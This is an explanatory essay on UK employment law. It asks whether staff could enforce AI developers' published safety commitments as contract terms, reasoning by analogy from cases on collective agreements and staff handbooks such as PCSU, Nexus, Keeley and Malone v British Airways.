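# Whether employees could enforce AI developers' safety commitments through their employment contracts

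## Collective agreements, employment contracts and developers' safety commitments

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each has published statements, usually called safety commitments, about what it will or will not do to limit the dangers of its models. These cover which tests it will run before release, how it will guard a model against theft, and when it will hold a model back. Most safety commitments are voluntary, and it is far from clear who, if anyone, could sue a developer for breaking one.

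A developer's own employees are one group that might be able to enforce its safety commitments. Unlike the general public, they have contracts with the company, and UK labour law has an established way for terms from other documents to become part of employment contracts. The standard example is the collective agreement, a deal between a trade union and an employer on pay and similar matters. The union and the employer normally cannot enforce it against each other, but a worker can sue over the pay rate in it because the rate has become a term of the worker's own contract.

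No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's safety commitment can become part of an employment contract in the way a collective agreement can. Any answer has to be argued by analogy from cases about railway pay, redundancy and union subscriptions. How far the analogy holds depends on details of how UK law incorporates collective agreements into contracts, which are easy to get wrong.

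### Between the union and the employer

Section 178 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines a collective agreement as any "agreement or arrangement" between one or more unions and one or more employers or employers' associations that relates to a matter on a statutory list. The list covers terms and conditions of employment, physical working conditions, hiring and dismissal, the allocation of duties, discipline, union membership, facilities for union officials, and the machinery for negotiation and consultation. It does not expressly mention when a company may release an AI model. A union that wanted to bargain over model safety would probably have to present its demand as one about the duties staff perform, or about how the company consults them.

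Under section 179, a court must presume that the parties to a collective agreement did not intend it to be a legally enforceable contract, unless it is in writing and contains a provision stating that they did. This presumption is conclusive, so neither side can use letters or witnesses to show that they meant the agreement to bind. If a written agreement does contain such a provision, the court must conclusively presume that the parties intended it to be enforceable. The parties may also choose to make only part of an agreement enforceable.

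Parliament and the courts arrived at this rule after about five years of back and forth. In 1969 Ford sued the unions at its British plants, relying on agreements that a joint negotiating committee had produced. The agreements did not say whether anyone could sue over them. In *Ford Motor Co. Ltd. v. Amalgamated Union of Engineering and Foundry Workers*, the High Court judge, Lane (1969), considered the general opinion that such agreements were unenforceable, as well as wording that would have been awkward to enforce, and concluded that the parties had not intended to create legal relations.

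That was a slightly strange use of the doctrine of intention to create legal relations. Courts normally use it to keep family and social arrangements out of litigation, and they treat deals between businesses as binding unless the evidence shows otherwise. In *The Demise of the 'Voluntarist Exclusion Zone?'*, the Strathclyde labour lawyer Brodie (2025) calls the ruling "very much an exercise in legal fiction", though one that suited the British tradition of keeping law out of industrial relations. At the time, Cline wrote in a Spectator comment piece, *Whose finger on the trigger?*, that the unions' win had "a Pyrrhic look about it". A ruling that these agreements were not legally binding was likely to provoke Parliament into changing the law to make them so.

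The Conservative government's Industrial Relations Act 1971 reversed the default, so that written collective agreements made from then on were presumed to be legally enforceable unless they contained a clause to the contrary. Commercial Motor, a road-transport trade magazine, explained the "new presumption in law" to its readers and remarked that many personnel specialists had by then become less keen on the idea of sacrosanct agreements.

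In the Commons debate of 1 February 1971, recorded in Hansard, the Labour MP Eric Heffer moved an amendment to reverse the clause. He relied on the Donovan Commission, a royal commission on industrial relations, which had judged that a move towards enforceability would be "not only useless but harmful" in the conditions of the day. He expected enforceability to make agreements rigid, prolong strikes and force unions to police their own members. He also expected unions to insist on an opt-out clause in every deal. Sir Derek Walker-Smith, a Conservative, answered that the presumption was easy to displace and that legal enforceability would be "a card of last resort", as it is for nearly all contracts. He added that Donovan had been writing about conditions before June 1968.

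Both men accepted that a union and an employer should be free to choose whether their agreement was legally binding, but they disagreed about what the law should assume when the parties had not chosen. Labour's view became law in section 18 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations Act 1974, which restored the older default in words close to those of Heffer's failed amendment. Section 179 of the 1992 Act re-enacts that default.

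### Between the employer and the employee

Incorporation is the process by which a term from another document becomes part of an individual's employment contract. The UK Supreme Court explained it clearly in *Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs v PCSU* (2024), called *PCSU* here after the Public and Commercial Services Union. The dispute was about "check-off", under which three government departments deducted union subscriptions from salaries and passed the money to the union.

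The judges explained that union officials who negotiate a term do not act as agents for the individual employees. The term becomes part of the employment contract because the employer and the employee separately agree that it will apply between them. They can copy out the words or refer to the collective agreement, which is then "simply a convenient reference point". Whether the resulting term is enforceable depends on what the employer and the employee intended. Section 179 does not affect this, because it governs the collective agreement, which is between different parties.

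The neatest way to make that agreement is a bridging clause, a sentence in the employment contract that brings in the terms of another document. Custom can also bring in those terms. If an employer has for years paid everybody the rates that the union negotiated, and both sides have treated this as settled, a court may infer that they agreed to those rates without writing the agreement down.

A bridging clause works the same way in a non-member's contract as in a member's, because incorporation depends on the clause, not on union membership. An employee can also rely on a term that the union won long before the employee arrived. In PCSU, the check-off arrangements went back to an offer that the Treasury made to staff associations in July 1965, while the individual claimants in two of the three actions had joined between 1986 and 2014. Joining a union does not by itself put any negotiated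 term into an employee's contract, because the union is not its members' agent for this purpose.

Many collective agreements state that they are "binding in honour only". Employers have argued that if an agreement is not legally binding between the union and the employer, its terms cannot become binding through an individual's employment contract. According to *Marley v Forward Trust Group Ltd* (1986), a case report by the human-resources publisher Brightmine, the Court of Appeal held that such words apply between the union and the employer and do not affect the terms of individual contracts.

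### One pay term, from the bargaining table to a wage claim

A dispute at the Tyne and Wear Metro, a light railway in north-east England, is an unusually complete example. It reached the UK Supreme Court as *National Union of Rail, Maritime and Transport Workers v Nexus* (2024), called Nexus here after the trading name of the operator, the Tyne and Wear Passenger Transport Executive. The court opens its judgment by placing collective agreements in "a legal twilight", and the history of the dispute supports that description.

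In 2012 staff in the lower grades received basic pay, a shift allowance set as a percentage of basic pay, and a "productivity bonus" of 25.5% of basic pay, which everyone received despite its name. During that year's pay talks Nexus offered to fold the bonus into basic salary. The unions accepted, and Nexus recorded the deal in a letter dated 10 October 2012. Nobody could have sued over the letter on its own, because it did not contain the statement that section 179 requires.

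The main collective agreement at Nexus was known as the Red Book, and the practice was to place each later deal with it, so that the deal became part of it. Every relevant employee had a written statement of terms containing the bridging clause "Your Terms and Conditions of employment incorporate the Collective Agreement", followed by a reference to the Red Book. The letter therefore changed each employee's contract without anyone signing a new one.

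The parties then disagreed about what the change was worth. Before the deal, a worker with basic pay of £100 and a 30% shift allowance (invented figures) would have received £155.50, including a £25.50 bonus and £30 for shifts. The deal raised basic pay to £125.50, but Nexus kept calculating the allowance as before, so the total stayed the same. The employees said the 30% now applied to £125.50, which would make the allowance £37.65 and the total £163.15, an increase of just under 5%. This is close to the average rise of about 5% that the claimants said the settlement should have produced, according to Employment Cases Update's *Tyne and Wear Passenger Transport Executive T/A Nexus v Anderson & Ors* (2018).

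In 2015 Steven Anderson and 69 colleagues took the point to an employment tribunal, complaining that Nexus had made unauthorised deductions from their wages. The unions were not parties. The tribunal found for the employees. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the result, though it thought the judge should have asked what a reasonable person with the background knowledge would have understood the words to mean, not whether to imply a term. Nexus lost again in the Court of Appeal, and in March 2019 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

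Nexus next sued the unions to have the letter corrected, arguing that it did not record what the negotiators had agreed. In November 2024 the UK Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the unions were the wrong defendants. Nexus and the unions had no legal dispute about any right between them, and a court could not rewrite the employees' entitlements without hearing the employees. The decision clearly shows that the legal rights belonged to the employees, not the unions. It also shows how slow this route can be, since when the court gave judgment, twelve years after the letter, there had still been no hearing on what the Anderson claimants should receive.

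### Which terms are suited to an individual contract

Pay provisions in a collective agreement are easy to treat as terms of an individual's contract. But much of a collective agreement concerns only the union and the employer, such as the stages of their disputes procedure, and no individual could sensibly sue over it. Courts therefore ask whether a provision is apt, meaning of a kind suited to be a term of an individual's contract. A provision that fails this test may not become part of the contract, even if the contract has a bridging clause.

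The leading authority is Alexander v Standard Telephones & Cables (No 2), a High Court decision from the early 1990s. A collective agreement provided that the company would select people for compulsory redundancy by length of service, but the company instead selected them according to the skills it needed. Long-serving employees claimed that the seniority rule was a term of their contracts and that the company had broken it.

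Mr Justice Hobhouse began with the individual contract, because a court must find the intention to include the term there. A collective agreement may exist and be relevant to the employee's job without showing that the parties intended to include the term in the contract. Brodie quotes him as saying that "very often the evidence will not be sufficient". Where no express words include the term, a court may still infer that the parties meant to include it, and the character of the provision matters a great deal to that inference.

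The claimants failed to establish that inference. The document was labelled a procedure agreement, and the judge read it as mainly a statement of policy between the company and the unions. The clauses around the seniority rule were not suited to individual contracts. The redeployment clause, for example, depended on another division of the company choosing to make an offer. The judge accepted that the seniority rule's wording could create individual rights, but he thought it too weak to show that the rule, unlike the clauses around it, was meant to be part of each employee's contract. He added that clear and specific words of incorporation in the main contractual document could have led to the opposite result.

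Brodie thinks the decision "more than contestable", since a rule that redundancy goes by length of service looks very much like a right that belongs to people with long service. He sees the same caution in a string of other cases:

- In B.L. (UK) Ltd v McQuilken, a redundancy agreement failed because it was "a long-term plan" and resembled a policy document.
- In Kaur v MG Rover, the employee had a bridging clause and the collective agreement promised, in capital letters, that there would be no compulsory redundancy. The Court of Appeal treated the promise as an aspiration.
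- In Hamilton v Fife Council, a provision that the council would normally advertise permanent teaching posts was "truly collective" in nature.

Malone v British Airways, on the number of cabin crew per flight, belongs in the same group.

Brodie's explanation is that section 179 has influenced judges more than its wording justifies. They came to see the results of collective bargaining as outside the law, and became reluctant to treat them as terms of the employment contract. He hopes that the Supreme Court's 2024 decisions will change this. In PCSU, the UK Supreme Court denied that section 179 embodies any policy against unions having rights, and treated the matter as one of the parties' intentions. Brodie finds this a remarkable view of the 1974 legislation, which he reads as deliberately keeping the courts out. But he welcomes the move towards treating collective agreements as ordinary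 sources of legal obligation.

The cases do not establish his view, though he may turn out to be right. By the time Nexus and PCSU reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that the pay term and the check-off term were in the employees' contracts. The judges therefore had no occasion to loosen the test for incorporating a term into a contract, and Alexander still has to be addressed.

Brodie also observes in passing that courts have been markedly readier to incorporate terms into employment contracts from documents that an employer issues alone, such as staff handbooks, than terms that a union negotiated. He regards this as unfair to unions. AI developers also write their safety commitments alone, which might help an employee who wanted to rely on one. But unlike a handbook, a safety commitment is meant mostly for people other than the company's staff.

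### What "unless the parties declare otherwise" qualifies

The rule that collective agreements are not binding unless the parties declare otherwise applies only between the union and the employer. People who apply it to employees as well tend to make one of two mistakes.

An employee can have a claim even if the collective agreement contains no declaration. The Red Book contained none, and Anderson and his colleagues won. A declaration would let the union and the employer sue each other, but it would not help an employee whose contract did not incorporate the agreement through a clause or custom.

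In some countries, collectively negotiated terms take effect more or less automatically. In Finland, for instance, an agreement that covers enough of a sector sets a legal minimum for every employer in it. British law has no such general rule. *Rectification, Employment Contracts, and Collective Agreements* (English, 2025) describes it as an oddity of the British system that these agreements have "no necessary legal effect" either between union and employer or between employer and employee. Giving them legal effect takes a further step, which differs between the two relationships.

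The 1992 Act treats the two relationships separately. Under section 180, a term in a collective agreement that restricts the right to strike can become part of a worker's contract only if the agreement is in writing, expressly allows for incorporation, and is available for workers to consult at their workplace during working hours. Every union that is party to the agreement must also be independent, and the worker's own contract must incorporate the term, expressly or by implication. These conditions apply whatever the position is under section 179.

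The Act also contains a narrow procedure that can put terms into employees' contracts over an employer's objection. An employer that recognises an independent union, meaning it accepts that the union may bargain for a group of workers, must disclose certain information that the union needs for bargaining. If the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body that deals with collective disputes, upholds a complaint about non-disclosure and the employer still refuses, the committee may award terms that become part of the employees' contracts. These terms come from the committee's award rather than a collective agreement, and they can only concern matters on which the employer already recognises the union.

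### What the safety commitments are

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models before release, with outside experts involved, and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. More companies joined later.

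The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments hosted an international summit in Seoul. The sixteen companies that initially signed agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this.

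A safety framework is a developer's own policy linking levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards. Some developers had one before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. The details differ, but the basic design is similar. The developer identifies a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. It tests new models for that capability and specifies the protections it should have in place once a model reaches a given level.

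No union negotiated any of the developers' safety commitments, so they are not collective agreements and the section 179 presumption does not apply to them. This helps employees little, because the presumption never prevented them from enforcing their own contracts, and its absence does not turn a public statement into a contract term. An employee would still have to show that they and the developer had agreed, in words or by inference, to make the commitment part of the employment contract.

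The reasoning in PCSU gives some support to the idea that employees could enforce safety commitments through their contracts. If a collective agreement is only a convenient reference point, a safety framework could presumably be one too, provided the contract refers to it. A developer's employee may well have a contract with no such reference. At Nexus, a clause named the Red Book, and there was a long practice of treating union deals as the source of employees' pay. An employee without equivalent wording would have to rely on inference, and would then face the same question about the document's character that defeated the claimants in Alexander.

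| | Collective agreement | Safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | One or more unions and one or more employers | A developer, alone or together with other companies at a government's invitation |
| To whom | Each other | Mainly governments and the public |
| Did a union or the staff bargain for it? | Yes, through a union | No |
| How it might enter an employment contract | A bridging clause or custom, if the term is apt | The same routes by analogy, but no court appears to have ruled on it |
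| Legal default | Not enforceable between union and employer unless it is in writing and states that it is; no effect on an employee's contract without incorporation | No special presumption; under ordinary contract law an employee cannot enforce it as a contract term unless it has become one |

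## The view that employees could already enforce published commitments

The most optimistic view for employees is that some safety commitments are already terms of their contracts, so the contracts don't need to be changed. An employee's lawyer would have to argue for this view from decisions about staff handbooks, from what developers tell recruits, and from the UK Supreme Court's 2024 decisions on collectively agreed terms. The handbook decisions are the strongest support. The recruitment evidence is weaker than it looks, and the 2024 decisions mostly settle questions that arise only once a term is in the contract.

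### Documents that employers write alone

Much of the argument rests on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Keeley v Fosroc International Ltd* (2006). Fosroc made Keeley redundant in July 2004. His written statement of terms did not mention redundancy, but it incorporated a staff handbook called "Policies for People". Under the heading "Employee benefits and rights", the handbook stated that employees with at least two years' service "are entitled to receive an enhanced redundancy payment". It gave no formula for calculating the payment, because the human resources manager who drafted it feared that departmental managers would miscalculate it.

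The High Court judge found against Keeley. He accepted that the sentence used the language of entitlement, but thought it should be read in light of the surrounding pages, which were about how the company would handle redundancies. Similar reasoning defeated the claimants in Alexander.

The Court of Appeal overturned his decision. Lord Justice Auld held that parts of a document can be contract terms even if the document is presented as a collection of policies. He considered how important the provision was to the overall bargain, or what the employee "undertook to work for". An important enough provision may be a term even if the employer worded it as information or kept some discretion over it.

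Auld also considered the wording, and said that a clear statement of entitlement "may have a life of its own" whatever surrounds it. He adopted a test that Lord Justice Dyson had suggested during the hearing. Under this test, a sentence's place in a handbook should make no difference if nobody could seriously argue that the same sentence would be unsuitable as a contract term when printed in the employee's own statement of terms.

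In Keeley, Fosroc had for years denied that it was contractually bound to make these payments, and the union and staff had sometimes gone along with that. Auld held that such evidence could not affect the meaning of the written clause. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defeat clear words in an incorporated document by producing emails in which its managers called the document voluntary.

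The claim did not fail for lack of a formula either, because Fosroc had admitted in its defence how it calculated the payments. Auld added that even a payment left wholly to the employer's discretion can be enforceable to some extent. In Horkulak, an earlier case about a discretionary bonus, the court had required the employer to assess the sum rationally and fairly. An employee would want to rely on this reasoning because safety frameworks leave a great deal to the developer's judgement.

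*Briscoe v Lubrizol* (2002) arguably goes further than Keeley. A man on long-term sick leave disputed, among other things, whether the company handbook or an insurance policy governed his benefits. The case summary *Briscoe v Lubrizol Limited* records that the handbook governed, though it incorporated the policy's terms. In a passage that Auld later quoted, Lord Justice Potter said that courts will not usually insist on an express reference to the handbook in the employee's written particulars, and that they often treat handbook language as binding even when it reads as "information and explanation". Summaries of the case differ on the outcome, but this does not affect the point about handbooks. Brightmine's *Contracts of employment* reports that the company dismissed the man lawfully, while *Briscoe v Lubrizol Limited* records that his conduct did not amount to a repudiation of the contract.

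*Department for Transport v Sparks* (2016) is a closer comparison with a safety framework than Keeley or Briscoe, because it concerned a procedure rather than money. The department's handbook set "triggers", the amounts of sickness absence at which managers could start formal action, and the department tried to impose new ones. The Court of Appeal held that the old triggers were contract terms, so the new ones did not bind staff who had not agreed to them, as Doyle Clayton's *Absence Triggers in Staff Handbook Incorporated into Employees' Contracts* (2016) explains. The department had argued that the procedure was only guidance, but according to Thompsons' *Sickness policy*, the court answered that a document consisting largely of guidance can still contain specific provisions with contractual force.

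That is a useful answer to the objection that a safety framework is mostly explanation and so cannot contain a binding promise. But the wording in Sparks was unusually favourable. According to Mondaq's *Are provisions contained in a staff handbook capable of being incorporated*, the relevant part of the handbook said that all its terms apt for incorporation would form part of the employee's contract. A developer has little reason to put a sentence like that in a document written for governments and the public.

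An employee without such wording could turn to Allen v TRW Systems, a redundancy-pay case. Daniel Barnett Employment Law (2013) reports that an employment tribunal rejected the claim because the written statement of terms did not refer to the policy. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the first tribunal was wrong and should have weighed a works council agreement, an express promise in the handbook, and the promises the employer kept repeating in correspondence. AI developers have also repeated their promises, but mostly to governments and the public rather than in letters to staff.

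How an employer communicates a policy also matters when an employee relies on custom. In *Albion Automotive Ltd v Walker and Others*, another redundancy-pay case, the court's list of relevant factors included whether the communication suggested that the employer meant to be contractually bound and whether employees reasonably expected the payment.

Where the words appear seems to matter less. The UK Supreme Court noted in PCSU that the lower courts had to piece together the civil servants' terms from codes, handbooks, manuals, memoranda, web pages and notices. So a court should not reject a safety framework merely because it exists only on a website. But it may still have to decide whether the framework is one of the documents the contract refers to. In *Harlow v Artemis International Corporation Ltd*, the employer argued that "the handbook" meant only a document entitled "Our Employment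 Practices". The judge remarked that this argument rested almost entirely on understandings "loosely derived" from the paperwork for the company's acquisition.

### From redundancy pay to model releases

It is settled that an employer can bind itself through a document it wrote alone. But the provisions in all these cases concerned the employees' own pay, benefits or treatment at work, which is a difficulty for an AI developer's employee. In Keeley, Auld described the "bargain" as the remuneration package, and thought redundancy terms particularly suited to incorporation because they are now a familiar part of such packages. A promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities isn't remuneration in any ordinary sense.

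To apply Dyson's test, suppose that an engineer's contract contained the promise from the Seoul summit that the company will not deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The company could not easily dismiss this as an aspiration, because it is worded as an undertaking. But it does not give the engineer anything. The sentence in Keeley, by contrast, identified employees as the people entitled to the payment. A court could accept that the company had made a firm promise about its models and still conclude that it had not made that promise to its engineers.

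Under the test, a court imagines the sentence in the contract to judge whether its content is suitable, but this doesn't show that the parties agreed to include it. In Keeley they had agreed, because the statement of terms expressly incorporated the handbook. Someone arguing for the employee could reasonably reply that printing the sentence in the contract must have had some purpose, and that argument would be strong if the sentence were actually there.

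The document's intended audience also matters. The judge in Keeley found that the handbook was the "first point of reference" for an employee with a query. A safety framework is addressed mainly to outsiders, although the developer's own staff have to carry out the tests and apply the safeguards it describes. Even so, an instruction about how to do a job is not normally a promise to the person doing it, and the employer can usually withdraw it.

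Under the handbook cases, a published commitment can bind a developer even if the developer wrote the document alone, called it a policy or filled most of it with guidance. The employee must still show that the developer agreed to be legally bound to its staff, and a bridging clause that brings the document into the employment contract may not be enough. The cabin crew in *Malone v British Airways* had clauses that expressly incorporated their collective agreements, but the Court of Appeal still refused to treat the agreed crew numbers as individual rights.

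### What developers tell recruits

An employee might answer that the safety promise was part of what they agreed to work for. People who join a developer because it has promised to be careful may value that promise at least as much as redundancy pay. Auld's question about how important a provision is to the bargain seems to allow this argument, even though he was thinking about remuneration.

The best-known evidence comes from *Musk v OpenAI*. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of abandoning its founding mission of developing AI for the good of humanity. OpenAI and Altman denied it. On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees, through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked the federal judge for permission to file a brief (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They included former research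 and policy leads and technical staff.

OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, which still controlled the business that developed its AI, and their brief concerned the company's plan to change this. The former employees told the court that executives had repeatedly stressed how important the structure was to the mission, and that it had helped with recruitment, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). They described the nonprofit structure as a critical condition of their own involvement, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. They also relied on OpenAI's charter, a published statement of its principles. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would breach the trust of employees who had joined because of those commitments, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft,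 OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict is weak evidence about employment contracts, in Britain or elsewhere, because the jury was deciding Musk's claims. The former employees had no claim of their own before the jury, and their brief supported an argument about the company's mission.

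The brief is decent evidence that some people choose to work for a developer because of what it promises about safety and governance. It comes from twelve people who opposed the restructuring, so it cannot show how common that motive is. It also does not concern the kind of promise in a safety framework, such as a commitment to test a model before release.

Even if every employee joined because of the developer's safety commitment, that would not make the commitment a contract term. Someone may join a firm because its office is near their child's school, and the firm may know this and have mentioned the location when recruiting them, but it has not promised never to move. The employee needs evidence that the developer agreed to keep its safety commitment as part of the employment contract.

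Keeley also limits when a court will consider recruitment conversations. If the written documents contain the whole agreement, the court interprets them without evidence of what either side personally believed. Otherwise, it can consider what the parties said and did, as the House of Lords accepted in Carmichael v National Power, a case about casual workers. A developer's promises to recruits are therefore most likely to help an employee whose written contract is incomplete.

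Memories would not be ideal evidence in any case. The trial judge in Keeley thought the witnesses' belief in their entitlement was "coloured by hindsight" and by disappointment. A developer would say the same about former staff who had fallen out with it. An offer letter stating that the company will follow its safety framework would be far better evidence, particularly if it described this as part of what the company was offering.

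### Why the union could sue in PCSU

The 2024 decisions appear to offer more general help, because the courts took a relaxed view of documents that had no legal force of their own. PCSU began with a letter of December 2013, in which the Minister for the Cabinet Office told the heads of government departments that it was "not desirable" for them to collect union subscriptions through payroll, a practice known as check-off. The attached guidance warned that departments that provided check-off could be legally obliged to continue it. The Home Office, the environment department and the tax authority nonetheless withdrew it between December 2014 and April 2015.

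This hurt the union badly. In November 2014, 13,584 of its Home Office members were paying their subscriptions by check-off, and 5,816 of them had not signed up for direct debit by the time check-off ended. The union recovered some of the lost subscriptions over the next few months, but about 3,000 were still missing in March 2015.

Individual employees sued for breach of contract and won, though their own loss was hard to identify because they were now receiving more pay each month. The union had lost the money, and it was not a party to the employment contracts. Under the old common-law rule of privity of contract, only the parties to a contract could enforce it, even if they had made it for somebody else's benefit.

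The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 changed that rule. Under section 1, someone outside a contract may enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. They may also enforce a term that purports to benefit them if the contract identifies them by name, class or description. This second ground does not apply if, on a proper reading of the contract, the parties did not intend the outsider to be able to enforce the term.

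Everyone accepted that the check-off term benefited the union and that the contracts identified the union. The dispute was about what the employer and employee had intended. A majority of the Court of Appeal ruled against the union in 2023. Section 179 stopped the union from enforcing the collective agreement behind check-off, so the majority thought the employer and employee could not have meant to let it enforce the same term through the employment contract.

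The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in November 2024. If a contract term benefits an identified outsider, there is a strong presumption that the outsider can enforce it. To defeat it, the departments had to show that they and their employees shared a positive intention that the union could not sue. The contracts contained no such term, so the court would have had to imply one, and the test for doing so is strict. The departments' argument that "everyone knows" collective agreements are not legally enforceable was not enough. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2024), Lord Burrows agreed that a union may enforce a term of an employment contract even if it cannot enforce the collective agreement the term came from.

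In principle, the same Act could let a union, or perhaps some other body, enforce a safety commitment. But the commitment would have to be a term of an employment contract, and that contract would have to identify the outsider who benefits. A promise to limit catastrophic risks benefits nearly everybody, and it is doubtful that a court would treat "everybody" as a class that the contract identifies. The judges in PCSU were cautious even about other organisations that receive money through payroll deductions, whose position they said might raise different issues.

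The decision also has a drawback for employees. The judges stressed that the test for implying a term is demanding where a contract is silent. This helped the union, because it prevented the departments from adding an unwritten exclusion, but an AI developer could use the same test against an employee who wanted a court to add an unwritten safety term.

### Brodie's prediction

Brodie argues in *The Demise of the 'Voluntarist Exclusion Zone?'* that PCSU and two other 2024 decisions, Nexus and *Tesco v USDAW*, have implications well beyond third-party rights. In *Tesco*, the court used the intentions of both the union and the employer to interpret a pay term. The "exclusion zone" is Brodie's name for judges' old reluctance to incorporate collectively agreed terms. He thinks judges should now expect such a term to have legal effect for individual employees unless there is a good reason why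 it should not.

Nexus gives Brodie some support. The Court of Appeal had held that a court could not correct the wording of the 2012 pay letter because the letter was not itself a contract. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. The employees' contracts incorporated the letter, so correcting it would change their legal rights, and that was reason enough to allow a correction. Brodie finds it striking that the judges did not ask whether this would undermine section 179.

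The part of Brodie's argument that best fits safety commitments concerns what he calls hybrid terms, which have both an individual and a collective side. He would like courts to incorporate these terms into employment contracts more often. In one of his examples, City and Hackney HA v NUPE, the court thought it arguable that trade union facilities at a hospital were a condition of service. An employee might argue that if union facilities can be part of an individual's conditions, so can the safeguards that govern his or her daily work. But the court found only that the point was arguable, and the facilities were for the staff, whereas an AI developer's safeguards may not be.

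Brodie presents his view of incorporation as a prediction. He writes that PCSU and Nexus have "the potential to be transformative", and that it is "to be hoped" that courts will treat hybrid terms more generously. Neither decision settled a dispute about incorporation, so later judges could accept both in full and still apply Alexander as before.

Brodie's argument has a more basic problem when applied to safety commitments. He wants courts to stop holding section 179 against terms that a union negotiated, a disadvantage that safety commitments never had. If he is right, union-negotiated terms may get the treatment that courts already give staff handbooks, and an AI developer's employee would still be arguing from Keeley. His reason for expecting the change is also specific to collective bargaining. He sees collective agreements as business bargains, which people naturally expect to have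 legal consequences. A safety framework isn't a bargain with the staff or their representatives.

His emphasis on reasonable expectations does carry over, and he says modern contract law takes such expectations more seriously than it once did. A developer that repeatedly told its staff they could count on a particular safeguard would be in a worse position than one that had only told the public. But the argument again depends on what the developer told its employees.

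### The employee with the best claim

Under existing law, the most promising claimant would be an employee whose contract incorporates the company's policies in general terms and whose employer includes its safety framework among the policies it issues to staff. That employee would start in roughly the same position as Keeley. The claim would be stronger if the offer letter mentioned the framework.

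Such an employee would do better to rely on a provision about staff than on one about models. If a framework promised that employees could report a breach without reprisal, it would be hard to argue that the promise was unsuitable for an employment contract. It would concern the employee's own treatment, as the triggers in Sparks did, and would comfortably pass Dyson's test. A promise to delay a dangerous model would be much harder to enforce, even for this employee. Someone with no bridging clause, who had only read the framework on the company's website before applying, would probably lose.

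## The view that published commitments are company policy and not contract terms

A developer's lawyers would probably start with *Malone v British Airways*, the closest decided parallel to a claim over a safety framework. The cabin crew in that case had a bridging clause and still lost. The lawyers would argue that a rule about releasing models is a policy on how the company runs its business, much like an airline's policy on how many cabin crew to put on a plane. They would also argue that staff cannot sue over such a policy, even if the company published it and meant it at the time.

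This argument is strong, mainly because the crew had much more to rely on than an AI developer's staff would have. It is less convincing on the point that decided the appeal, the fear of what a few individuals might do with the right.

### Fifteen crew on a Boeing 747

In 2009 British Airways had about 11,500 cabin crew based at Heathrow, and about 96% of its cabin crew belonged to the union Unite, according to the Court of Appeal's *Malone & Ors v British Airways Plc* (2010). The law set a minimum crew for each type of aircraft, but the airline and the union had agreed on higher numbers because the standard of service the airline sold required more people. For a long-range Boeing 747 with three classes, the legal minimum was 12 and the agreed number was 15.

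A collective agreement of November 2005 set out the agreed numbers. Section 7.1 stated that "all services will be planned to the current industrially agreed complements". A complement is the number of crew on a flight, and a table gave the figures. The agreement did not state that it was legally enforceable, so the union could not sue on it.

Elizabeth Malone, one of three lead claimants, had a contract dating from 1976. Its bridging clause provided that the agreements "from time to time in force are deemed incorporated into this contract". The clause referred her to those agreements for details of her hours, notice, holidays, sickness benefits and "general matters". Another part of the clause applied the agreements only so far as they were "applicable to your particular appointment".

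After making an operating profit of £878 million in 2007/8 and a heavy loss the following year, the airline decided to save £140 million on cabin crew. Months of talks failed, partly because two rival branches of Unite refused to negotiate together. In October 2009 a manager emailed all cabin crew to say that the airline would remove one purser, a middle-ranking crew member, from every long-haul flight out of Heathrow. The most senior crew member, who normally only supervised, would now help to serve passengers. Crew numbers would still be above the legal minimum. Over 5,000 crew members sued for breach of contract.

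### Six reasons in the High Court

Sir Christopher Holland tried the case over five days in February 2010. In the High Court's *Malone & Ors v British Airways Plc* (2010), he listed six considerations, none of them conclusive by itself:

- The airline and the union never said that they meant the crew numbers to be legally binding, either on each other or through individual contracts. He admitted that such a statement would have been surprising, since the union wanted the highest numbers it could get and talk of enforceability would not have helped.
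- Both sides knew that there was a legally enforceable minimum, and the agreement mentioned it separately from the agreed numbers.
- Malone's contract did not readily point to crew numbers. They could only fall under "general matters", which he found unconvincing.
- The provisions could not sensibly have been set out in her contract.
- An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work may require it to supply enough colleagues to prevent injury. A duty to supply extra colleagues for the sake of a better product would be "novel".
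- The words "will be planned" might express an aspiration. He called this a minor point.

Under the fourth consideration, he sketched a clause that the parties could have written. It would have set the crew on long-haul flights at the number that the airline and Malone's union agreed from time to time, and never below the certified minimum. Nobody argued that her contract contained such a clause, and he remarked that "it is not for me to draft the contract". He thought the exercise showed how unreal the claim was.

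However, he wrote a workable contract term about crew numbers in one sentence, which suggests that the subject could go into a contract and that the crew's problem was the lack of such wording. An AI developer's employee could make the same argument about a rule on model releases, but would also lack the wording needed to enforce it.

The judge concluded that he was reading an agreement for deploying 11,500 employees, and that it was "not the stuff of 11,500 individual contracts".

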